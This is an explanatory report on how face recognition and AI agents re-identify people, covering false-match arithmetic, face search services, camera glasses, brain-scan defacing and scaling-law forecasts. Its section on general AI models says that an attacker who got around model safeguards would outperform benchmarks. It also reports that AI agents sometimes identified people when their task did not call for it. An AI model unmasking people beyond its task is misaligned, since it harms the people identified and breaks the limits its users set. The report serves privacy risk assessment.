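Some amateur investigators have used AI to draw the hidden part of a face before trying to identify the person. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people online had the chatbot Grok "remove" the mask. They used the resulting picture to wrongly identify the agent as Steve Grove, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The mistake did them little harm, but it linked Grove's name to a killing.

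Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, tested the idea on press photographs of 91 US senators wearing masks. They had ChatGPT and Gemini draw each senator's covered features, then used two face recognition systems to compare the redrawn faces with official portraits. The table shows how often the systems failed to match a redrawn face to the right senator.

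| False match rate (FMR) | Missed by ArcFace | Missed by AdaFace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in a million | 52.3% | 44.5% |

Both systems missed almost nobody at any of these settings when tested on ordinary unmasked photographs of other people. Cooper and Farid conclude that redrawn faces are unsuitable for identification.

For a search of the whole web, that is clearly right. At an FMR of one in a million, a gallery of 10 billion images would return about 10,000 pictures of strangers, and the search would still miss about half of the people sought. It is less clear for an investigator with only 20 suspects. At an FMR of one in 100, the right suspect would match over 90% of the time, with about 0.2 false matches on average.

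But those false match rates come from real photographs. The study did not measure how often a redrawn face matches a stranger, which is the kind of mistake that affected Grove. The senators are also famous, and Cooper and Farid note that a model may redraw public figures better if its training data included many pictures of them.

### How outside knowledge shrinks the gallery

Suppose a web gallery holds one photograph each of 100 million people, and the search has an FMR of one in a million. By the N × FMR rule, about 100 strangers will score at or above the threshold. FPIR is then practically 1, so the search would raise an alarm for anybody, and an alarm is no evidence that the person is in the gallery.

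The man on the train has information that the software doesn't. He knows which city he was in, and he can guess the woman's age. If city and age rule out all but one in a thousand people in the gallery, 100,000 people remain and the expected number of false candidates falls from 100 to 0.1. If she is in the gallery and the search finds her, hers will be the only remaining face about 90% of the time, because the chance of no false candidates is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000.

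An attacker can filter the candidates after he searches, instead of filtering the gallery first. If the service shows him all the candidates, he can open each page and discard anyone of the wrong age or in the wrong city. At a minute per page, checking 100 candidates would take him less than two hours.

The 90% figure assumes that false matches are independent and that a person's age and city don't affect their chance of one. Age does affect it, and similarity can have a large effect. Among the young men born in Ghana in Grother's results, the FMR was more than 20 times the nominal rate.

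| People left in the gallery | FMR among them | Expected false candidates | Chance that a target who is found stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 100 | Practically 0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 20 in a million | 2 | 14% |

In the last row, outside knowledge still helps a lot, because two wrong faces are much easier to rule out than 100. But the attacker would need another fact, such as the name of her employer, to be confident of the answer.

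The calculation also assumes that the outside knowledge is correct and never rules out the right person after the search has found her. The search and the outside knowledge can fail together, because an old photograph tends to score lower and the page it comes from may name a city she has since left.

A second photograph of her would help less than the formula implies, because a woman who resembles her in one picture will probably resemble her in the next. If false matches were independent from one photograph to the next, only one stranger in a trillion would match both, which leaves practically none in a gallery of 100 million.

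### When the target has no photograph in the gallery

A high benchmark score can also make the danger look greater than it is. If only one passer-by in five has a photograph in the gallery, an algorithm with a hit rate of 99.9% can find at most 20% of passers-by. One user told BuzzFeed News that he got no matches when he searched Clearview AI's gallery of web photographs with his personal pictures. At the time, the company claimed to have more than three billion images.

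The attacker may not realise that the target is missing. In the example with 0.1 expected false candidates, a search for somebody who is not in the gallery still leaves exactly one wrong face about 9% of the time. How far the attacker should trust a lone face therefore depends on how many targets are in the gallery and can be found:

| Share of targets who are in the gallery and found | Chance that a lone candidate is the right person |
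|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% |

Someone trying to name strangers on a train has no good way to know which row applies. Young professionals with public profiles may be closer to the first row, and pensioners who avoid the internet closer to the second.

An attacker who finds a photograph of someone may still not learn their name. Gobronidze says that PimEyes aims to find the web pages where a face appears, not to identify people. If 60% of targets are in the gallery, the search finds 90% of those, and half of the pages found reveal a name, the attacker names 27% of targets. An algorithm that never missed would raise this only to 30%.

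People who avoid social media may still end up in a gallery, because others post photographs of them. Grother lists weddings, conferences and company websites among the places where someone could easily get a picture of another person's face.

### Clearview AI and camera glasses

Clearview's customers include law enforcement agencies. The title of Vlačihová's article on Clearview and PimEyes, *60 miliard tváří*, gives a figure of 60 billion faces, 20 times the number of images in the BuzzFeed report. If Clearview's gallery has grown that much, it will contain photographs of many more people and 20 times as many possible false matches, so an investigator will need either a stricter threshold or more outside knowledge.

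Clearview is now trying to automate the search for that knowledge. Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts* describes InquiryIQ, a prototype that takes the result of a face search and looks online for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, accounts and associates. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, also describes automated research into a person's background. Such a tool could help an investigator rule out a false match. But if the investigator has already accepted the wrong face, the tool will produce a detailed file on an innocent person, and the detail may make the match look more convincing.

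Clearview is also fighting a fine from the UK's data protection regulator. It argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Clearview's hit rate would fall to zero for people whose photographs it deleted, however good its algorithm was.

Camera glasses make it easier to take the first photograph. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), a face recognition vendor's blog post, describes two Harvard students who looked at strangers on a train through smart glasses and got their names, home addresses and relatives on a phone before the next stop. They combined the camera with face-matching software and the websites of data brokers, which publish people's addresses. The post gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not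 how often it does.

Meta's plans for its own glasses were closer to a watch list. In June 2026, WIRED reported finding code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in Meta's phone app. The code would compare faces captured by the glasses with face data on the user's phone, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026). Horne writes in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (2026) that the feature did not appear to be enabled and that Meta said it was only exploring the technology. Miller reports in *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) that Meta removed the code within days.

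FPIR would suit such a feature because most people the wearer passes are not stored on the phone. With 500 people stored and the casino's FMR, the glasses would give the wrong name for about one stranger in 2,000. They could not correctly name anyone outside the 500. However, WIRED found that Meta could send updates to the database, so its size might not have depended only on whom the wearer knew.

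### General AI models

Someone who wants an easier way to name a stranger might try a chatbot that accepts pictures. OpenAI tested GPT-4V, an early model of this kind, on photographs of celebrities, politicians and private individuals, using its own employees as the private individuals. OpenAI reported that it could make the model refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone. That figure measures how well the refusals work, not whether the model could have named the people.

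An open model that did try to answer was unreliable even with famous faces. In a small test in *VLMs Need Words* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B recognised Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each, but Cristiano Ronaldo in only one of four and Lionel Messi in none. It twice mistook Messi for Ronaldo. Private people should be harder still to recognise, since training data is unlikely to include many labelled pictures of them.

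Other tests measure related skills. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (2025) uses protocols similar to those for ordinary face recognition software, so it measures how well models match faces, not how well they recall names. *MultiPriv* (2025) tests whether models can link scattered pictures and documents to the same person, but it counts a refusal as a failure. A capable model with strict safeguards may therefore score low, and an attacker who got around those safeguards would do better than the score suggests.

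No published test appears to measure how often a current general model can name private people from photographs alone. That rate may not matter much if the model can use tools. OpenAI (2025) says its o3 model can crop images and search the web as part of its reasoning. A model with access to a face search engine would not need to recognize the face itself, and its success would depend mostly on the engine's gallery.

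### Following one known person

A stalker knows who the target is and wants to find pictures of her, perhaps to learn where she has moved. The false non-match rate (FNMR) comes closest to measuring how often the stalker would miss a picture, because each picture of her on the web is compared separately. The miss rate for a search is less useful, since testers count a search as a success once it returns the right person, even if it misses most of her pictures.

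If 40 pictures of her are online and FNMR is 10%, the stalker finds about 36 of them with a single probe. That FNMR would be terrible for a passport gate, but the four pictures the search misses give her very little protection. FNMR is also calculated with every picture weighted equally, though one that shows her new front door may matter more than the other 39 combined.

AI can now help with that last step. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports results from DoxBench, a test of working out where photographs were taken. In that test, o3 identified the right metropolitan area 99% of the time from clues such as street layouts and architecture. For pictures of people at private homes, o3 with web search and image zooming had a median error of 1.09 km. That could tell a stalker which part of the city to search, though not which home is hers.

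The stalker can also wait for new pictures. PimEyes sells alerts that notify a user when a face appears in a new place online. Its cheapest listed plan includes ten alerts, and its most expensive includes 500. An alert is a watch list with one person on it, and the new web pictures correspond to the casino's visitors. PimEyes advertises more than 50 million index updates a day. If each update added one stranger's face, an FMR of one in a million would produce about 50 false alerts a day. A company would find that intolerable, but someone who knows the target well could dismiss 50 strangers in a minute or two.

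### Linking a pseudonymous account to a named one

A woman uses a dating site under a false name. A colleague who suspects that the profile belongs to someone in their office of 200 people can compare its picture with the staff portraits. The verification rates, FMR and FNMR, come closest to describing this case. At an FMR of one in 100,000, the expected number of false matches is 0.002, so a match is strong evidence of who she is if the colleague is right about the office. If the colleague is wrong, the most likely result is no match.

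These rates leave out everything on the account except the face. Many pseudonymous accounts show no face, but their owners still mention jobs, places and hobbies. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can combine such details with public evidence to identify someone, sometimes when their task did not call for it.

For this kind of attack, researchers usually report precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall (the share of true links that the attacker finds). *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization* cites a study in which AI agents used text to match Hacker News profiles to LinkedIn identities, with up to 55% recall at 90% precision. Older methods had almost no recall. At 90% precision, one proposed link in ten is wrong. A curious colleague who can check further might accept that error rate, but an employer who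 plans to dismiss someone should not.

Precision depends on how many of the accounts have a match, just as the share of correct casino alarms depends on how many cheats visit. If most of the account owners had no LinkedIn page, the same agents would probably propose more wrong links for each correct one.

Low cost also lets an attacker pursue more targets. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports spending between $1 and $4 per profile on an agent that searches the web and tries to name the owner. Investigating 1,000 accounts could therefore cost $1,000 to $4,000. An attacker with that many targets becomes more like a watch-list operator, because there are too many results to check by hand.

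### Tracing a released dataset, and the direction of attack

Researchers often release medical scans, interviews or photographs without names. An attacker can start with either a known person or an unnamed record. In a population-to-sample attack, an employer who has photographs of a particular employee looks for her record in the dataset. In a sample-to-population attack, the employer picks an unnamed record and tries to find out which person in the world it belongs to.

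*Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes the population-to-sample attack as notably easier than the reverse. Suppose a comparison has an FMR of one in 10,000. If the employer compares one employee with a dataset of 84 people, the expected number of false matches is 0.0084, but it rises to 6,000 if the employer compares one unnamed record with 60 million people.

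If the employer knows that the employee took part, the closest standard measure for the easier attack is rank-one success in closed-set identification. In a brain-scan study that Clunie and colleagues describe, the right scan ranked first for 83% of 84 volunteers. Rank-one success doesn't account for how likely the target is to be in the dataset. A person picked at random from a country of 60 million has about a one in 700,000 chance of being among 84 participants. If the employer searched for people picked this way, using a threshold with an FPIR of 1% and a hit rate of 83%, only about one match in 8,600 would be correct.

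So the easier attack is easy only for someone who already has a reason to think the target took part, such as a relative, a colleague or an insurer with a record of the hospital visit. An attacker without such knowledge could compare everybody's photographs with the 84 records, one person at a time, but that amounts to the harder attack. It requires five billion comparisons and, at the same FMR, produces an average of 6,000 false matches for each record.

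Web face search has made the harder direction practical for some datasets of ordinary photographs. *Large image datasets* (2020) warns that anyone could pay a small fee to use a face search engine to identify people pictured in ImageNet, a large public image collection. The paper includes a picture of one such service but gives no success rate.

A leaked database of face templates creates a similar risk. *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) studied attackers who turn a template back into a picture of a face and search with it. The attack succeeds only if real photographs of the person appear among the top candidates and the attacker then picks them out. A rank-five hit rate would measure only the first step, so participants had to match reconstructed faces to the top five candidates. The paper concludes that picking people out by eye is a real threat.

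Text can also identify people. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, 125 of them with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available AI tools to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. This sample-to-population attack worked because a description of someone's research can be nearly unique. Six is a quarter of the 24 interviews but only about 5% of the 125, so the risk to a typical scientist in the dataset depends on how Li chose the 24.

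Less distinctive information can identify people only in small populations. *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images* (2021) tried to link 126 people's genetic records to public photographs of them. The software estimated sex, hair colour, eye colour and skin colour from each photograph, and the researchers compared these estimates with the genetic data. They found that success depended strongly on how many people they were matching against. If those traits divided people into 72 equally common types, each type would include about two of the 126 people, but about 14,000 people in a city of a million.

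## Can a re-identification rate from a small study be extended to a whole population?

Re-identification studies are usually small, because the researchers must know the true identity of everyone whose record they try to match. A rate from 84 or 182 volunteers is then cited in arguments about a city or a country. Brain scans are a good case for examining whether a rate can be extended this way, because a group at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has measured the small-study rate several times, and others have tried to work out what would happen in a larger population.

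### From a head scan to a face

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head is a three-dimensional image that covers the skin as well as the brain, so it includes the shape of the face. Researchers normally delete the participant's name before sharing a scan, but the face stays in the data unless they remove it separately.

*Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2021) describes how to turn the grid into a picture. Software finds a brightness level that separates the head from the surrounding air, deletes detached fragments, and converts the rest into a surface. A rendering program then produces 81 images from different angles and under different simulated lights. The images look roughly like black-and-white photographs, but without hair or skin colour. The face may also be slightly distorted because the person was lying down with padding against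 the ears.

The team matched the faces with Azure, Microsoft's commercial face recognition service. The gallery held ten of the images rendered from each participant's scan, and the probes were five photographs of each participant. For each photograph, Azure returned the 50 most similar scans with a confidence score for each. The team added up each scan's scores over the five photographs and counted a success if the participant's own scan had the highest total.

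### Match rates from 2019 to 2025

*Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues, 2019) describes the first test, which had 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89. Azure ranked the right scan first for 70 of them (83%) and in the top five for 80 (95%).

In 2021 the team added 73 people and used a newer Azure model, which matched 153 of 157 (97%). A larger gallery makes the task harder, so the improvement probably came from the software. Schwarz (2023), in *Face Recognition and De-Identification of Research Brain Images with mri_reface*, then reported results for 182 people and for other kinds of scan:

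| Scan | Matched to the right person |
|---|---|
| MRI, FLAIR (a common structural type) | 178 of 182 (98%) |
| MRI, T1 (another structural type) | 176 of 182 (97%) |
| Computed tomography (CT) | 131 of 167 (78%) |
| Positron emission tomography (PET), older scanners | 32% to 41%, depending on the tracer |
| PET, newer scanners | 49 of 53 (92%) |

Microsoft has since restricted access to its face recognition service. Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants*, therefore tried free software on MRI scans and photographs of 182 participants. The best packages matched 58% to 59% of participants. Two older methods that compare details in pairs of pictures matched nobody. Random guessing would be right about once in 182 tries, so free software is still a serious threat in a gallery of this size.

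The photographs in these tests were about as good as an attacker could hope for. The volunteers posed indoors for iPad photographs, facing the camera or turned about ten degrees from it, and in the first two studies their scans were at most six months old. An attacker with one holiday picture from eight years ago would probably do worse, but none of these tests measured by how much.

### A closed-set rate

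Every photograph in the main tests had a matching scan in the gallery, and the researchers took the highest total as the answer without setting a threshold. The 98% is therefore a rank-one success rate for closed-set identification in a gallery of 182. It does not show how an attacker could tell that the person they are looking for never took part.

This suits some attackers. One motive Schwarz lists is that of a son or daughter who knows their father is in a study and wants to find out his amyloid status (amyloid is a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease). That person doesn't need a threshold, because the father's scan is certainly among the study's scans.

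In 2021, Schwarz and colleagues said that their test represents an attacker who has reason to believe the target took part. They considered the opposite attack, which starts with an unknown scan and tries to match it to anyone on earth, much more difficult but "not implausible". They argued that a 97% match rate suggests scans carry about as much facial information as photographs, and that software can already find a photograph among more than 12 million with a failure rate below 1%.

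The argument is weak, because a matcher that would fail on a whole country could also get 98% in a gallery of 182. Suppose that for each person, one stranger in 10,000 has a scan that matches the person's photographs better than the person's own scan does. The chance that none of the other 181 people is such a stranger is (1 − 0.0001)^181, or 98%. In a gallery of a million, an average of 100 strangers would rank above each person, and almost nobody's own scan would rank first.

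### Removing the face

Before sharing a scan, researchers can "deface" it by deleting the voxels that contain the face. In 2021, Schwarz and colleagues tested three popular defacing programs and one of their own, mri_reface, which replaces the face with an average one.

They also tried a more skilled attack on the three programs that delete the face. The attacker fills the hole with an average face, which gives the software a complete face and lets it use any surviving features, such as the eyes.

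| Program | Scans in which Azure found a face | Matched in the basic attack | Matched after filling the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 157 | 153 (97%) | – |
| mri_deface | 18 | 16 (10%) | 52 (33%) |
| pydeface | 20 | 16 (10%) | 59 (38%) |
| fsl_deface | 5 | 5 (3%) | 44 (28%) |
| mri_reface | 157 | 47 (30%) | – |

A later version of mri_reface reduced the rate from 30% to 7% (11 of 157). The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which runs one of the largest public collections of brain scans, has since approved the program for use in its current phase, according to *Implementation and Validation of Face De-Identification (de-facing) in ADNI-4*.

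### The Pittsburgh simulation

Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, argue that even the rates for defaced scans exaggerate the danger, because a real attacker would have to choose from far more than 157 people. Their example is a study of adults aged 20 to 49 in Pittsburgh, where about 865,000 people fit that description. No dataset has scans and photographs of that many people, so they used a simulation.

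The researchers gave each simulated person 1,000 random numbers in place of a face. They then made a noisy copy of each person's numbers and had a program find the original closest to each copy. The program made more mistakes as the noise increased. They adjusted the noise until the program was right about 10% of the time among 157 people, to imitate the basic attack on scans defaced with pydeface, or about 38% of the time, to imitate the skilled attack. Then they kept the noise fixed and increased the number of people.

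| What the attacker knows about the participant | People to choose from | Skilled attack | Basic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| That they are in the original small group | 157 | 37.6% | 9.6% |
| Black woman aged 25–29 | 6,500 | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| Woman aged 25–29 | 70,000 | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Woman aged 20–49 | 423,000 | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Adult aged 20–49 | 865,000 | 0.6% | 0.03% |

Jwa and colleagues conclude that the real risk from defaced scans is low, though they call the rates for the skilled attack potentially worrisome. Even at 8.6%, an attacker who accepted the top match for each of 157 scans would get about 14 right names and 143 wrong ones, and would have no score threshold for telling them apart.

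The simulations started only from the re-identification rates for defaced scans, not from the 97% rate for intact ones. The results therefore support sharing defaced scans, but they are not evidence that sharing intact scans is safe.

### US and European rules

In the United States, the Common Rule covers federally funded research on people and treats data as identifiable if an investigator can "readily" ascertain who the person is. Jwa and colleagues think defaced scans do not meet that definition when success rates are this low.

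The HIPAA Privacy Rule, which covers health records, offers two ways to de-identify data. The first is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including full-face photographs and "comparable images", provided the data holder has no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Under official guidance, knowing about studies of re-identification methods does not by itself count as actual knowledge. The second is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Jwa and colleagues conclude that defaced scans with coded identifiers meet either standard.

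The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. It treats defaced and coded scans as pseudonymised at best, so they are still personal data and the regulation applies in full. Better face recognition hardly changes this, because the law never treated the scans as anonymous.

Some parts of the American conclusion depend on the simulation more than others. The guidance on actual knowledge would apply whatever the success rate was. But "readily" and "very small" are judgements about likelihood, which could change if the attacker had a shorter list of candidates.

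### Objections to the simulation

Jwa and colleagues concede in their discussion that an attacker who already knows that someone took part doesn't have to search the whole population of Pittsburgh. ADNI has about 5,000 participants at roughly 50 centres, so an attacker who knows which centre the target attended has about 100 scans to choose from. That is fewer than in the 2021 study, so the small-study rate doesn't need to be extended. If the scans still have faces, the relevant figure is closer to 97% than to 0.6%.

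The paper also describes its attacker in two incompatible ways. In the threat model section, the attacker starts with a person and looks for that person's scan, but in the discussion, the attacker starts with a scan and looks for the person. Only the second description fits the simulation. Under the first, the gallery is the dataset, and Pittsburgh's population affects only how likely a random resident is to be in it.

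Even an attacker who starts with a scan may have fewer candidates than the table suggests. Shared datasets usually give a participant's exact age, but Jwa and colleagues used census figures in five-year bands. An exact age would cut the 6,500 Black women aged 25 to 29 to about 1,300. Interpolating between the simulated results gives a success rate of about 16% for the skilled attack, almost twice the 8.6% in the table. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the information that accompanies shared brain scans and found that the main weakness was demographic details such as age, sex, race, income and location.

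The most technical problem is that the simulation gives everyone roughly a one in ten chance of being identified, whereas the 10% rate for pydeface averages two very different groups. Azure found a face in 20 of the 157 defaced scans and matched 16 of those 20 (80%). It could not enrol the other 137, so those people had no chance of a match.

This could make the simulated rates for larger populations too low. If most of those 16 scans would still match in a gallery of 6,500, the rate would stay near 10% instead of falling to 0.8%. But Azure chose among only 20 faces, which is much easier than choosing among 157, so the true rate for a full gallery may have been lower. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

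Jwa and colleagues defend their conclusion by pointing out that the only reported re-identification attacks on research data have been demonstrations by privacy researchers. They also argue that many brain studies record little that could harm a participant. This second argument is reasonable for a study of reaction times, but less so for one that includes dementia diagnoses.

### An extrapolation that was too low

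A wrong assumption about how people differ has misled researchers before, in a dispute over phone location records. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured how many people an attacker could single out by knowing a few places and times where they had been. Two such points were enough to single out 86% of people in a dataset of 200,000. El Emam's method predicted that this share would fall to 30% among a million people, but the measured share was about 70%.

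El Emam's method in effect assumed that each person is either unique or has exactly one double. Farzanehfar and colleagues proved that this always gives the lowest possible estimate of the risk. Forecasting how quickly a success rate falls therefore requires a realistic model of how similar people are to one another.

### The scaling law

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) proposes a model to predict correctness, written κ(n), the share of people whom an attacker identifies correctly in a gallery of n. For face recognition, κ(n) is the rank-one success rate.

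In exact matching, the attacker knows something fixed about the target, such as a postcode and a date of birth. People with the same details form a group, and the attacker has to guess among them. Suppose a gallery of five has two people with unique details and three who share theirs. The attacker is certain to identify the first two and has a one in three chance with each of the others, so correctness is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 5 = 60%. Each group adds exactly 1 to the sum, so correctness is always the number of groups divided by the number of people.

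To forecast correctness, one therefore needs to know how often a newcomer to the gallery starts a new group. The model uses a Pitman–Yor process, a standard tool in statistics with two parameters, d and α. If n people form K groups, the next person starts a new group with probability (α + dK)/(n + α), and otherwise joins an existing one, usually a large one. Averaging over all the ways this can turn out gives the expected correctness:

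κ(n) = [ Γ(1 + α) × Γ(n + d + α) ÷ (Γ(d + α) × Γ(n + α)) − α ] ÷ (n × d)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Rocher and colleagues convert d and α into two quantities that are easier to interpret. The entropy, h, measures how well the attacker's information distinguishes people on average. The tail complexity, γ, describes how the groups vary in size. γ is −1 if everyone falls into a fixed number of equally common types, and 1 if there is a long tail of increasingly rare types.

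Correctness depends heavily on the tail of the distribution. With an entropy of 40 bits, correctness for the whole world is 99% if the tail parameter γ is 0 and 45% if it is 1. The popular rule that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on earth is based on the assumption that all types are equally common.

Faces don't fit the model exactly, because two photographs of one person are never identical. Rocher and colleagues acknowledge having no theoretical guarantee for such cases. They treat a face template as a kind of fingerprint and rely on tests to check whether the formula still works.

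### From two measurements to a forecast

The method needs correctness measured at two or more gallery sizes. A computer finds the h and γ that best fit the formula to those measurements, giving more weight to the larger galleries, and then calculates κ for the population of interest.

In the paper's example, an attack identifies 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000. The scaling law predicts about 21% in a gallery of 10,000. Someone extending the trend by eye might expect 61%, assuming that each tenfold increase lowers the rate by 19 points.

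A simple example shows why the rate can fall so steeply as the population grows. Suppose people come in 2,150 equally common types, and an attacker can tell types apart but not people of the same type. Among 100 people, hardly any two share a type, and the attacker identifies 98% correctly. Among 1,000, the attacker identifies 80%. Among 10,000, nearly every type has several members, and an attacker who guesses one person per type is right about 2,130 times, or 21%. Adding more people after that adds almost no correct identifications.

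### How far the forecasts can be trusted

Rocher and colleagues tested the method on 476 curves from published studies and datasets. They fitted the formula to the small galleries and compared its forecast with the measured result for the full gallery. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical error, in percentage points. The last column gives this error for random guesses about the same cases. "Robust" matching is their category for machine-learning methods, including face recognition.

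| Increase in gallery size | Exact matching | Robust matching | Random guess, robust matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.1 | 10.2 | 19.1 |
| 100 times | 12.2 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| 1,000 times | 29.0 | 23.4 | 28.7 |

The introduction gives an error of 5.1 points for a tenfold increase, as if it applied to all the curves, but the detailed results give that figure only for exact matching. The error is twice as large for the category that includes faces. The scaling law still does much better than the curves other researchers have used. At a tenfold increase, an exponential curve was off by 17.5 points and a polynomial by 26.2, which is worse than random guessing. At a thousandfold increase, the scaling law is only slightly better than a guess.

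The best-known forecast extrapolates even further. Rocher and colleagues start from published results for FaceNet, Google's face recognition network, on galleries of up to a million faces. They predict that FaceNet would correctly identify 62% of people from one photograph each in a gallery of all 7.53 billion humans, about 7,500 times the size of the largest gallery tested. The true figure could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower, and newer software would probably do better.

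The contrast with other methods is more convincing than the figure of 62%. Among 100 people, FaceNet did about as well as a program that recognises authors by their writing and one that recognises phones by their contacts. Those two fail quickly once the population passes 100 to 1,000. By the formula, with FaceNet's γ of 1.0, each tenfold increase in the gallery removes only about 5% of the remaining successes. In the simulation by Jwa and colleagues, a tenfold increase removes more than two thirds when the gallery is already large. Both results could be right, since FaceNet's is for photographs and the simulation's is for scans with most of the face missing.

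Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the FaceNet forecast, but related work supports the slow decline. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites a study by Vareto and colleagues that used galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which rank-one success fell by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in gallery size. This pattern can hold only over a limited range, because a constant fall would eventually take the rate below zero.

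*Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) tests a similar law on searches for objects and landmarks in up to 100 million pictures. It also explains why small tests are too optimistic. Suppose one stranger in a million looks more like the probe than the right person does. In a gallery of 10,000 strangers, the right person still comes first 99% of the time, almost as often as somebody with no lookalikes. In a gallery of 10 million, the right person almost never comes first. A small test contains too few lookalikes to count, so Meivar and Avidan estimate how common they are from the highest scores that strangers get. Using 5% of the pictures, this method predicted the full result to within about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while simple counting was too high by 0.037 to 0.068. However, that 5% was already five million pictures, and the full set was only 20 times larger.

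### Applying the formula to brain scans

The 2021 scan study gives one match rate, 97%, at one gallery size, 157. The scaling law needs at least two. With only one, h and γ can take many values, and the forecast for Pittsburgh's 865,000 adults depends almost entirely on the choice:

| Assumption about faces in scans | Correctness at 157 | Correctness at 865,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A long tail of rare types (γ = 1, as for FaceNet) | 97% | 93% |
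| About 3,000 equally common types (γ = −1) | 97% | 0.3% |

The first assumption seems closer to the truth, since intact scans preserve much of what makes a face distinctive. But a rendered scan lacks hair and skin colour, and FaceNet's γ comes from photographs. The Mayo Clinic group could calculate match rates for smaller subsets of its 182 participants to get more points for the curve. This would probably not help much, because the software missed only four people, too few to show how the rate changes with gallery size. A useful test would need thousands of scanned volunteers, or a gallery with thousands of other people's scans added.

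### Average and individual risk

The target must also be in the gallery to be identified correctly, so achieving the 62% forecast for FaceNet would require a labelled photograph of everyone alive.

Correctness is an average, which is the greater difficulty for someone deciding whether to join a study. Two datasets of 1,000 people could each have a correctness of 5%. In one, every participant might have a 5% chance of being identified. In the other, an attacker might always identify 50 people with scars or unusual features and never identify the other 950. The scaling law gives the same prediction for both, because its only input is the share of successful attempts. Rocher and colleagues say that a low average does not show that a data release is safe. They make the same point about high averages, since a system that is right 99% of the time may always fail on the same group of people.

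The number of victims can also rise while average correctness falls. At 62% correctness, FaceNet would identify about 4.7 billion of 7.53 billion people, far more than the million faces in the gallery where researchers tested it.

The defaced scans provide some evidence that risk varies from person to person. The strongest attack tested on each of the four defacing programs matched 33%, 38%, 28% and 30% of participants. If chance alone had decided who was matched each time, about 1.6 of the 157 participants would have been matched after all four programs, but eight were. The software also recognised men more often than women after defacing, though Schwarz and colleagues could not tell whether the defacing programs or Azure caused the difference. If a hospital quoted its volunteers an average risk of 30%, that figure would be far too low for those eight people.

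## Do standard recognition tests show whether an altered face is anonymous?

Newspapers blur the faces of witnesses, and researchers who share photographs sometimes replace the faces with computer-generated ones. Developers of these methods need evidence that nobody can recognise the people in the altered photographs, and they usually get it from an ordinary verification test.

### The usual test

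The tester uses a recogniser trained on ordinary photographs to compare each altered face with an unaltered photograph of the same person. If the score falls below the verification threshold, the tester counts the face as protected. The protection rate is therefore the false non-match rate (FNMR). A paper on anonymisation can report an FNMR of 95% as 95% privacy, although a passport gate with the same rate would fail to match 95% of travellers to their own passports.

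*Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) describes the fall in recognition accuracy as the field's principal measure of privacy. It defines an image as private if a face recognition model has almost no chance of identifying the person correctly. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods, uses nearly the same definition but requires it to hold for any recogniser. An experiment can try only a few recognisers, so a good result shows only that those few failed to identify the people in the altered images.

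A failure to match is also weak evidence about where the right person ranks among the candidates. In an invented example, an attacker has portraits of 1,000 people and altered photographs of five of them. The verification threshold is 0.60.

| Altered photograph | Score against own portrait | Other people who score higher | Rank | Verification test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | no match |
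| 2 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | no match |
| 3 | 0.37 | 3 | 4 | no match |
| 4 | 0.31 | 8 | 9 | no match |
| 5 | 0.12 | 412 | 413 | no match |

An attacker who looks at the top ten candidates for each photograph will see the right person four times out of five, even though the protection score on the usual test is 100%. Ten portraits picked at random would include the right person one time in a hundred.

Wei and colleagues give 0.1% and 0.01% as common false match rates for these tests. At 0.1%, on average about one of the other 999 people scores at or above the threshold, so an altered face that narrowly fails to match would rank about second. A stricter threshold raises the protection rate because more comparisons fail, but it doesn't change anyone's rank.

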